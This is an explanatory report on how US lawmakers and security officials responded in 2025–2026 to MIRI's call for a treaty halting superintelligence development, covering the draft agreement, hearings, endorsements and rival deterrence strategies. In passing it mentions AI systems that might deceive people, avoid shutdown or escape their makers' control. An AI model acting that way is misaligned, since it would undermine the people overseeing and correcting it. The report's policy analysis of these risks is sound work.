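# How lawmakers and security officials responded to MIRI's call for a treaty against superintelligence, 2025–2026

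## What MIRI asks of governments, and how a demand becomes policy

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies openly say they intend to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, believes that anyone who succeeds with present methods will most likely cause human extinction. It asks governments to stop these attempts worldwide through an agreement under which the major powers would halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and would inspect for compliance and enforce the halt. In September 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later MIRI published a full draft of the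 agreement. Over 2025 and 2026 the demand reached legislators, their staff and security officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

### From technical research to policy

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. When Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, the three wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Its last big technical push started in 2017, and by December 2020 Soares was writing that it had "largely failed".

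MIRI turned to policy in 2023 and announced the change in a strategy update in early 2024, giving two reasons. Its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AI reached general human ability. The public and policymakers had also listened to warnings of extinction more readily than MIRI had predicted. The institute still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but argued that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely". Lisa Thiergart, who ran the research programme, disagreed in a footnote. She wrote that research remained MIRI's greater advantage, and that she expected more from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

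In May 2024 MIRI said it mainly wanted to persuade policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially people with a background in national security. It also wanted to reach the general public, because elected officials want to please the public. MIRI said it would not soften its message. It expected ordinary legislative bargaining to weaken any law until it was useless, so it wanted officials to accept the whole argument first. Besides a global halt, MIRI made a smaller request, the "off-switch", which asked governments and companies to prepare the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they later decide to. A legislator can support the off-switch without supporting a halt.

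Some readers of that strategy rejected its premise. One commenter put the risk of human extinction from AI below 20 percent, against the more than 80 percent that he attributed to several people at MIRI, and objected that the institute offered no predictions anyone could check before the catastrophe. Disagreement about the size of the risk matters more for MIRI than for most campaigners, because someone who thinks the danger is modest can still support safety testing but would find it much harder to justify a worldwide halt that might last decades.

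### What officials had heard before 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a separate nonprofit, published an open letter in which Elon Musk and hundreds of others called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky answered in *TIME* magazine that the letter understated the problem. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Near the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs.

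Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Nobody in the administration had sought MIRI out, but the article soon came up at a White House press briefing. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The Independent reported that she and several others in the room chuckled.

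Later that year, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, ran a series of closed-door meetings on AI with senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. They invited Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, to the session on "doomsday scenarios", which had sixteen attendees. Schumer opened it by asking each guest for the probability that AI would end in disaster.

Bourgon (2023) told the senators in his written statement of 29 November that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding would lead to loss of control. Many of his requests were for ordinary regulation. He wanted a new federal office with power to license frontier development, a registry recording the location, owner and use of advanced AI chips, and more money to enforce export controls. He also proposed a global coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until there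 was a scientific consensus that it was safe. They would gather frontier hardware into a limited number of large clusters under uniform monitoring, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Bourgon had already outlined most of the 2025 draft in 2023. The largest change was in who would lead the coalition. Bourgon asked the United States to lead it, with its allies using export controls against countries that stayed outside, and he did not mention China. MIRI's 2025 draft had the United States and China lead together, with equal power to block decisions.

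### The draft agreement of November 2025

MIRI wrote in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, that members of the House and Senate, among others, had asked it for concrete legislative proposals, but it did not name them. Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team presented a version of the agreement in August 2025. In November the team published the fifteen-article text, with commentary, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI published a much shorter *Summary* (2026) for general readers in May 2026. The November paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics.

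According to the preamble, the treaty's purpose is to prevent the creation of ASI "under present conditions" and so reduce the chance of human extinction. Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy ASI, to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so, and to permit no activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Article II's working definition of ASI is any AI with enough superhuman ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that safely, so the drafters added a presumption that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI, whatever it claims.

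Those limits are compute thresholds, legal triggers that depend on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs while training a model.

| Activity | What the parties agree to |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list |
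| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Chip cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip | Only in a declared facility under monitoring |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below what companies were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but the cap on post-training is meant to keep anyone from improving them much. The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could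 therefore evade the reporting rule, but would struggle to train a model above the ceiling.

The treaty would create two bodies. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides policy by consensus, so each member can veto the other's proposals. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of checking that parties comply. Governments have 120 days to find their large chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors then monitor how owners use the chips, and the technical body tracks new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the Council's agreement.

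Parties may ask for a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, and the host country must then open the site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. To address this, the draft lets both countries run independent verification through their intelligence services, with full access to everything the technical body learns. Other parties have less protection, since they can recommend amendments but only the Council can adopt them.

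A cap on computing power would not hold for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough to escape reporting. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Parties also may not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of that research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. Each government sets up an agency with power to punish violations, and inspectors may interview researchers and track their employment.

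The drafters are least comfortable defending the ban on research, and they call such bans "normally a bad idea" but unfortunately necessary in this case. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) described checking that countries had stopped their research as one of its weak points. The ban also raises a constitutional question in the United States. The drafters' closest domestic precedent is the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule is compatible with the First Amendment, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it.

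**Countries outside the agreement.** Parties must help with, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop ASI development in countries that have not joined. MIRI's *Summary* stresses that parties need not enforce the ban on these countries themselves. By default, they must refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. A country that withdraws from the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them under supervision.

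Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is building ASI or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means, such as trade and asset sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must explain its actions publicly, stop once the threat is gone, and take no territory. The other parties agree not to retaliate. A single state can act on its own judgement, since the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

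Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a stretch, because the article preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs", and a country training an AI model has not attacked anyone. Most of the precedents they cite are actions states took without a treaty authorising them: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. David Abecassis, a co-author, describes the whole agreement as a "defensive military coalition". This provision comes most directly from the 2023 *TIME* article, and is the one politicians are most likely to leave out.

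### The treaties it copies

Nearly every other article has a model in arms control. The preamble and Article I follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and the technical body resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Challenge inspections, dispute settlement and much of the withdrawal language come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chip registers and on-site checks follow START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, and factory monitoring comes partly from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The drafters' precedents for a numerical cap are the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

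Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows such a plan can be put into effect, but that whether it would work is a separate question. In his talk, Scher listed ways AI differs from the precedents. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. The same improvements that make AI more dangerous also make it more useful, and most people do not yet regard it as a weapon. He also compared the market for the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol, roughly $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is loose because one figure is a yearly market and the other a share value, but it is hard to dispute that more money is at stake in AI.

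MIRI also admits that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and it sketches a gradual route. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This makes it harder to judge how close a government has come to MIRI's position, because many people who oppose a halt would also welcome an early step such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

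### Five levels of response

Officials can respond to a demand like this at five levels, which differ in how far they commit themselves or their institution.

The lowest level of response is contact, in which an official or staff member meets the campaigners, reads their material or takes a briefing, as the four senators did when they invited Bourgon. Contact shows that the campaigners have access and perhaps that the official is curious. Next is a public statement, in which someone endorses the concern or the remedy under their own name, as several former security officials did when they praised the book in 2025. In a hearing, a legislative committee takes evidence on the record, as a Senate subcommittee did in May 2023 when it questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Schumer's forum was not a hearing in this sense because no committee took testimony in public.

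A bill is a proposed law with a sponsor and a text, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills never reach a vote. A government position commits the state, through its head, a minister or an official negotiator. In 2024, for example, the United States and China reached an understanding to keep AI from making decisions on nuclear weapons, although this did not result from any demand for a halt.

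A higher-ranked response doesn't necessarily contain more of MIRI's proposal. A senator might fully endorse a global halt in a speech, while a bill two levels higher might only require reports on where chips are.

### How the United States makes a treaty

The president, acting through diplomats, negotiates and signs a treaty. The Constitution then requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all hundred attend. If the Senate consents, the president ratifies the treaty. The House of Representatives has no vote on the treaty itself.

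The House would vote on carrying out a treaty like MIRI's, because the obligations fall largely on private companies and Congress would have to turn them into domestic law. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Congress passed after the United States ratified the convention. They also expect that the government might have to compensate owners whose chips it took. Presidents can conclude some international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both chambers. MIRI calls its text an "agreement," but that does not determine which route it would take.

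A bill declaring that the United States should seek an international agreement is a much smaller step. It needs a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. It binds no other country, and it cannot make the president succeed or, in practice, even try very hard. Presidents have often treated such instructions as advice, arguing that the Constitution puts them in charge of negotiations. The same bill may also contain a domestic ban, which would bind companies in the United States, but MIRI thinks that falls far short. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause on its own might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

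### What would tie a lawmaker's act to MIRI

Other organisations make similar demands. ControlAI, a campaign group that also wants a ban on superintelligence, briefs legislators in several countries. FLI ran the October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scher and colleagues cite that statement and present their draft as showing what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The three groups are independent, so a legislator who signs FLI's statement or attends a ControlAI briefing has responded to that group, not to MIRI.

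The best evidence of MIRI's influence is a lawmaker naming the institute, its staff or the book as a reason for acting. An official record listing someone from MIRI as a witness or adviser is nearly as good. Distinctive borrowed text can also be strong evidence. A ban at exactly 10^24 FLOP, a limit of sixteen H100s or a council of two countries would point to the November draft. The August version gave the council another name and set the chip limit at eight H100s, so a bill with those features would suggest that its drafters used the earlier text.

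An ordinary resemblance between a policy and MIRI's proposals is little evidence that MIRI influenced the policy. Anyone who wants to restrain a dangerous technology by treaty will think of nuclear weapons, and the whole field uses the word "superintelligence". MIRI also borrows wording from lawmakers, having adapted its definition of AI from a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley. Timing is no better as evidence, because an act that follows the book by a few weeks may owe more to an accident or a scandal. MIRI itself lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the events that could move governments quickly. When MIRI reports that it met a lawmaker, that is fair evidence that the meeting happened but weaker evidence that it changed anything.

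MIRI's legal status can also hide its influence. As a tax-exempt charity, it faces limits on lobbying, and it wrote in its 2024 strategy update that it works closely with organisations that are freer to advocate. One of them could take a MIRI idea to a congressional office, and the public record would then name only that group.

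## Former security officials respond to the book and to the treaty idea, 2025

On 25 June 2025, nearly three months before the book came out, a former Pentagon official suggested to the House Select Committee on China that the United States might need a treaty on superintelligence. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In its notice of the hearing, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), the committee said it would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI.

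### Beall's testimony

Mark Beall helped launch the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, which brought AI into the armed services. He later co-founded Gladstone AI, which works on the security of frontier models, and by 2025 he was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The other witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank.

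In his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall argued that the United States is in two races with China. One is for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other is toward ASI, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". He wrote that if any nation developed ASI under current conditions, the world could face an existential crisis.

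Beall's policy had three parts: protect, promote and prepare. To protect its lead, the United States would stop Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing or downloading American technology. It would promote American AI by deregulating, speeding up military use, and selling it abroad before allies had to choose a Chinese alternative. The treaty came under "prepare". Beall recalled the Cuban missile crisis and wrote that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived" and that "we may need a treaty that channels competition away from mutual destruction". The United States would keep outcompeting China in everything else while the two governments held a narrow dialogue on superintelligence. If they could find adequate ways to verify compliance, "maybe there could be a deal".

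Beall was more cautious when he spoke to the committee. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), shows that he left out the line about survival, changed "existential crisis" to "crisis", and never used the word "treaty". He now proposed talking to China only if very powerful and uncontrollable systems looked imminent, and assured members that he was not suggesting "Facebook friend requests". He said the country should be neither "techno-optimist" nor "doomers". His firmest request was for a classified programme to test AI systems for weaponisation and loss of control.

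Even the written version differs greatly from MIRI's proposal. Beall wanted American AI companies to speed up, and his treaty would cover only superintelligence. He did not explain how a government could let frontier development accelerate and still stop short of superintelligence. That difficulty led MIRI to ask for a halt to all frontier development. Still, both plans depend on verification and an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and Beall's dialogue would fit the early steps that MIRI later sketched.

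### What the members asked

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to asking for a treaty. He said domestic rules would not be enough, because China worried him more than American companies did, and he wanted a "Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". When he asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable, Mahnken said "we are so far from that at this point", because nobody knew how AI would develop. Mahnken suggested that the United States start by leading its allies towards a democratic approach.

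Moulton then turned to Beall, who named three subjects on which the United States had to decide what it wanted: AI's effect on the strategic balance, lethal autonomous weapons, and ASI, which he said might be as far above humans as humans are above snails. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what an agreement on ASI should contain. Moulton seems to have been thinking mainly of weapons. He had just quoted his own newspaper article about autonomous weaponry, and he repeated that America had to win the race. The Geneva Conventions regulate how armies fight but do not abolish them, so an agreement on that model would be much weaker than the treaty MIRI proposed.

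Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the question closest to MIRI's own concern. She understood Beall's testimony to mean that ASI was one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She too ran out of time and asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

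Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI systems would soon do their own research and development, and asked what red line China must not cross. Beall said it was the point at which an AI system can build its own successors. But the remedy he proposed was government testing and expertise, and Moran agreed in the end that "we have to win this race". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip of a rogue AI army and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The act would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". His condition applied to release, whereas MIRI believes a superintelligence could kill everyone before its developer releases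 it.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and predicted that the first nation to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Chairman John Moolenaar similarly spoke of a new Cold War. He also promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location to keep smugglers from diverting them to China. MIRI's draft treaty would also require knowing where chips are, but Moolenaar wanted that information in order to preserve an American lead.

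The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, but found most of the session to be orchestrated rhetoric about beating China, with some excellent questions in between. The transcript supports both views. Members from both parties took loss of control seriously, but most of those who raised it also said that America must win. Nobody mentioned MIRI, its staff or the forthcoming book, and Beall did not link his treaty proposal to MIRI in his testimony.

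### Five endorsements of the book

MIRI sent advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to people whose praise might help the book, including former security officials, and asked for their opinions. The book's website lists five endorsements under "National Security". None of the five endorsers is listed with a current government post.

**Jon Wolfsthal** was President Obama's senior adviser on arms control and nonproliferation, and now directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. He is the only one of the five who plainly accepts the extinction claim. He wrote that the book makes "a compelling case" that AGI will "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation, and that the companies' incentives to keep building will prevail unless governments "take collective and effective action". He did not specify the action, which could be a treaty halting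 development or, arguably, a shared system of safety tests.

**Jack Shanahan**, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Joint AI Center that Beall helped to launch. He is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", the book's main claim, but concedes that this may be "a failure of imagination on my part". He still wanted prudent steps against the worst outcomes, and thought the book's "important proposals for global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserved "serious consideration". That falls short of support, and he did not say which proposals he meant, but he is the only endorser to commend the book's remedies specifically. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still want precautions against it, although an indefinite worldwide halt would be a drastic one for a risk they consider unlikely.

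**Suzanne Spaulding**, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, led what is now the government's main cybersecurity agency. She called the issue "incredibly serious" and said it demands attention, but added that "you don't have to agree with the prediction or prescriptions in this book" to find it thought-provoking. She therefore took no position on the extinction claim or the treaty. A shorter list of praise on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site includes her first sentence but omits the reservation, so readers could easily take her for a supporter. That list does include Shanahan's scepticism.

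**R.P. Eddy**, a director at the National Security Council under President Clinton with a background in counterterrorism, wrote the most urgent of the five. He begins with "This is our warning" and tells readers to "demand the guardrails". He clearly thinks the danger is real, but he did not say how likely extinction is or whether the guardrails should include a ban. An earlier version opened with "I wish this wasn't real", which comes a little closer to accepting the book's argument.

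**Brooke Taylor**, listed as chief executive of the company Defending Our Country, wrote that an AI war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The wording adapts Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement about nuclear war, which Beall's line about survival also recalls. Taylor did not mention extinction or any agreement between governments.

| Endorser | Accepts the extinction claim? | Asks for collective action by governments? | Backs a ban by treaty? |
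|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfsthal | Yes | Yes, without saying what kind | Not in the endorsement |
| Shanahan | No, sceptical | Wants prudent steps and thinks the "global guardrails" deserve consideration | No |
| Spaulding | Takes no position | No | Takes no position |
| Eddy | Treats the danger as real; gives no view on its likelihood | Asks for "guardrails" but does not say from whom | No |
| Taylor | Does not mention it | No | No |

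None of the five endorsed a treaty, and all of them wrote before MIRI published its draft agreement, so their praise does not indicate what they think of the agreement's terms.

Wolfsthal's institution, the Federation of American Scientists, recommended something much milder. On 18 September 2025 the federation and FLI brought about 80 people, including the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, to the US Capitol to discuss AGI and national security. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants discussed AI systems that might deceive people or avoid being shut down, and broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious risks even if nobody knows when it will arrive. They favoured "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking whatever happens.

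The federation's policy options accordingly include independent government testing, war games, information-sharing with AI companies, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The international option is closer coordination with allies, including confidence-building measures. None of the options is a ban or a treaty with China. The federation offered them for discussion without attributing them to any participant, so they do not show that Wolfsthal had changed his mind, only how far his personal warning was from what a mixed group of security experts was ready to put to lawmakers. FLI, not MIRI, paid for the event.

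### How much solicited praise proves

MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, posted before the book's publication, describes the security response as a surprise. Bourgon reported that people he knew in Washington had not expected Shanahan to comment. Some readers thought he was making too much of it, because publishers print only favourable comments and a campaign can approach any number of famous people and keep the ones who say yes. One reader contrasted this with a job reference, where the applicant must choose from the few people who have worked with them. Few of the endorsers were in a good position to judge the technical argument, and on this view their approval was very weak evidence that the book is right.

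MIRI's defenders largely conceded that point but argued that the endorsements still mattered. Other people working on AI safety had sought similar endorsements for years and failed, and now former officials were willing to attach their names to a book with such a blunt title. MIRI's staff added that they had not sent out many copies. They had chosen recipients mainly for how useful their support would be, often without knowing their views on AI, and had expected both Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree strongly. They received few hostile replies, though some people never answered and may have disliked the book.

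The reply makes a persuasive case that by 2025 a former official could take this subject seriously in public without much embarrassment. It does not show how common that view was among security officials, because MIRI did not say how many of them it had approached. One sympathetic reader also guessed that the book would have received roughly the same praise in 2021. If so, the endorsements reflect the book's persuasiveness more than a change of mood in Washington. Endorsing the book also did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who called the book "sober", had written in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

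Bourgon also wrote in his post that many of the serving members of Congress, executive branch officials and staff he had spoken to "declined to comment publicly, often despite giving private praise". MIRI is the only source for this, and some of the praise may have been politeness. But if the account is accurate, retired officials were more willing to speak publicly about extinction than those still in office, and a count of public statements would miss some private sympathy.

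### FLI's statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 FLI released a one-sentence statement whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Calling for a prohibition went further than any of the book's endorsements from security figures. The text and a selection of the signatories appear in FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, by Chase Hardin (2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026.

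Two of the signatories had held more senior security posts than anyone on MIRI's list. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama. Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasted their position with that of White House officials, who were dismissing such fears at the time. (FLI donates to Transformer's publisher.) Wolfsthal and Beall also signed. Of the security figures named in Hardin's announcement, only Wolfsthal had also endorsed the book.

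The list was politically broad. CBS News reported that the organisers had included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to try to reach President Trump's supporters, and that several British and European parliamentarians had signed. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 names at the launch. In a later newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported almost 65,000, including seven former members of Congress from both parties. FLI also published a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said that superintelligence should not be developed until it was safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 percent favoured unregulated development.

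Signing committed these people to less than MIRI wants. The sentence they signed does not mention a treaty, China, inspections or the use of force. It also does not specify whether the prohibition should be national or worldwide, so a law that applied only in the United States would satisfy it. Nor does it specify which present-day activities count as developing superintelligence. A company could therefore argue that its next large model is not superintelligent and carry on, which MIRI's compute thresholds are designed to prevent.

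Even the signatories disagreed about how strict the statement was. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Beall warned against superintelligence "without proper safeguards", which fits his June testimony. Wolfsthal went further, writing that such technology "must not be unleashed" until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. His position is close in spirit to the halt MIRI wants, but it lets the companies partly judge what is safe.

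MIRI may have influenced Wolfsthal's decision to sign, since he had praised the book some months earlier, but FLI had also funded the September event that his programme helped run.

### Deterrence and competition instead of a halt

Most of the published security thinking on superintelligence in 2025 started from rivalry between the United States and China, and its simplest version held that America should build it first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from Gladstone AI, Beall's former company, cited that recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for more government involvement. It warned that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If superintelligence would give its owner an unmatched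 advantage, which the report said was possible, poor security could hand that advantage to China.

At the June hearing, Mahnken said the United States could lose to China by letting it steal American innovations, but also "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. This is a serious objection to an American pause, but a weaker one to MIRI's proposal, which would have both countries stop together and inspect each other. Mahnken would presumably answer that such an agreement was too far off to plan around.

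Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a more developed alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired a national commission on AI and security; and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with defence contracts. They also fear that an AI project could escape its makers' control. But they reject a Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect rivals to sabotage, and a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want many of the capabilities that make AI dangerous, so neither side would believe the other had stopped, and a treaty without verification would be ineffective.

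The main idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country comes close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals have strong reasons to stop it, because they lose if the project succeeds and may also lose if it gets out of control. They could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate if necessary to physical attacks on data centres, which are large, vulnerable and hard to hide. A government that expects this response should therefore hold back from making the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and using AI to strengthen America's economy and military. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center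 for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* presented the paper to policymakers as "a call to action".

Deterrence has a large advantage over MIRI's plan because it does not require a treaty. It relies on what states would probably do if they were frightened enough, and it lets companies continue developing useful AI. Mahnken, who did not discuss the paper, also expected data centres to become military targets.

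But the comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, and better algorithms can produce a dangerous system on hardware that a rival has watched for years without alarm. A government might attack too early, over an ordinary commercial model, or realise too late that it had missed a dangerous one. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If they do, a threat that depends on recognising the decisive moment will be hardest to use when it matters most. The threat also would not protect anyone from a company that lost control of a system its rivals had not judged worth attacking.

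MIRI's Article XII, which lets parties sabotage or bomb an ASI project as a last resort, involves many of the same acts as deterrence. Under MIRI's draft, an attack would follow evidence that somebody had broken an agreed rule or was building ASI outside the agreement. Under deterrence, development continues and each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. MIRI's version would give an attacker clearer grounds and perhaps fewer occasions to act, if Washington and Beijing had agreed to the rules. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubted that the two governments could agree on anything verifiable, and designed their plan for a world without such an agreement.

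## Briefings and first contacts in the US Congress, September 2025 to February 2026

Many of the serving officials Bourgon had spoken to declined to comment publicly on the book, but two members of Congress openly connected themselves with MIRI in the six months after it came out. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book in a hearing and then announced a bill that Soares had advised on. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, released a video of a briefing that Yudkowsky and Soares had helped give him. Sherman proposed more research and Sanders wanted a moratorium on new data centres, both of which fall well short of a global halt.

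### Who briefs for MIRI

MIRI (2025) said in a fundraising appeal on 1 December that Bourgon, Soares and the researchers of its Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, had done most of its talking to policymakers and national security professionals. They focused on the US federal government. The researchers also answered federal agencies' requests for comment, briefed people in government and gave them papers.

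MIRI did not say in the appeal how many of these briefings there were or which offices were involved. Its newsletters of March and June 2026 added the Sanders meeting but no totals. In the appeal, MIRI reported that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. MIRI was raising money and so had a reason to report success, and members of Congress are often polite to visitors. But it was fairly modest about results, conceding that nobody could yet tell how much of this would turn into action and that world leaders were a long way from coordinating a response.

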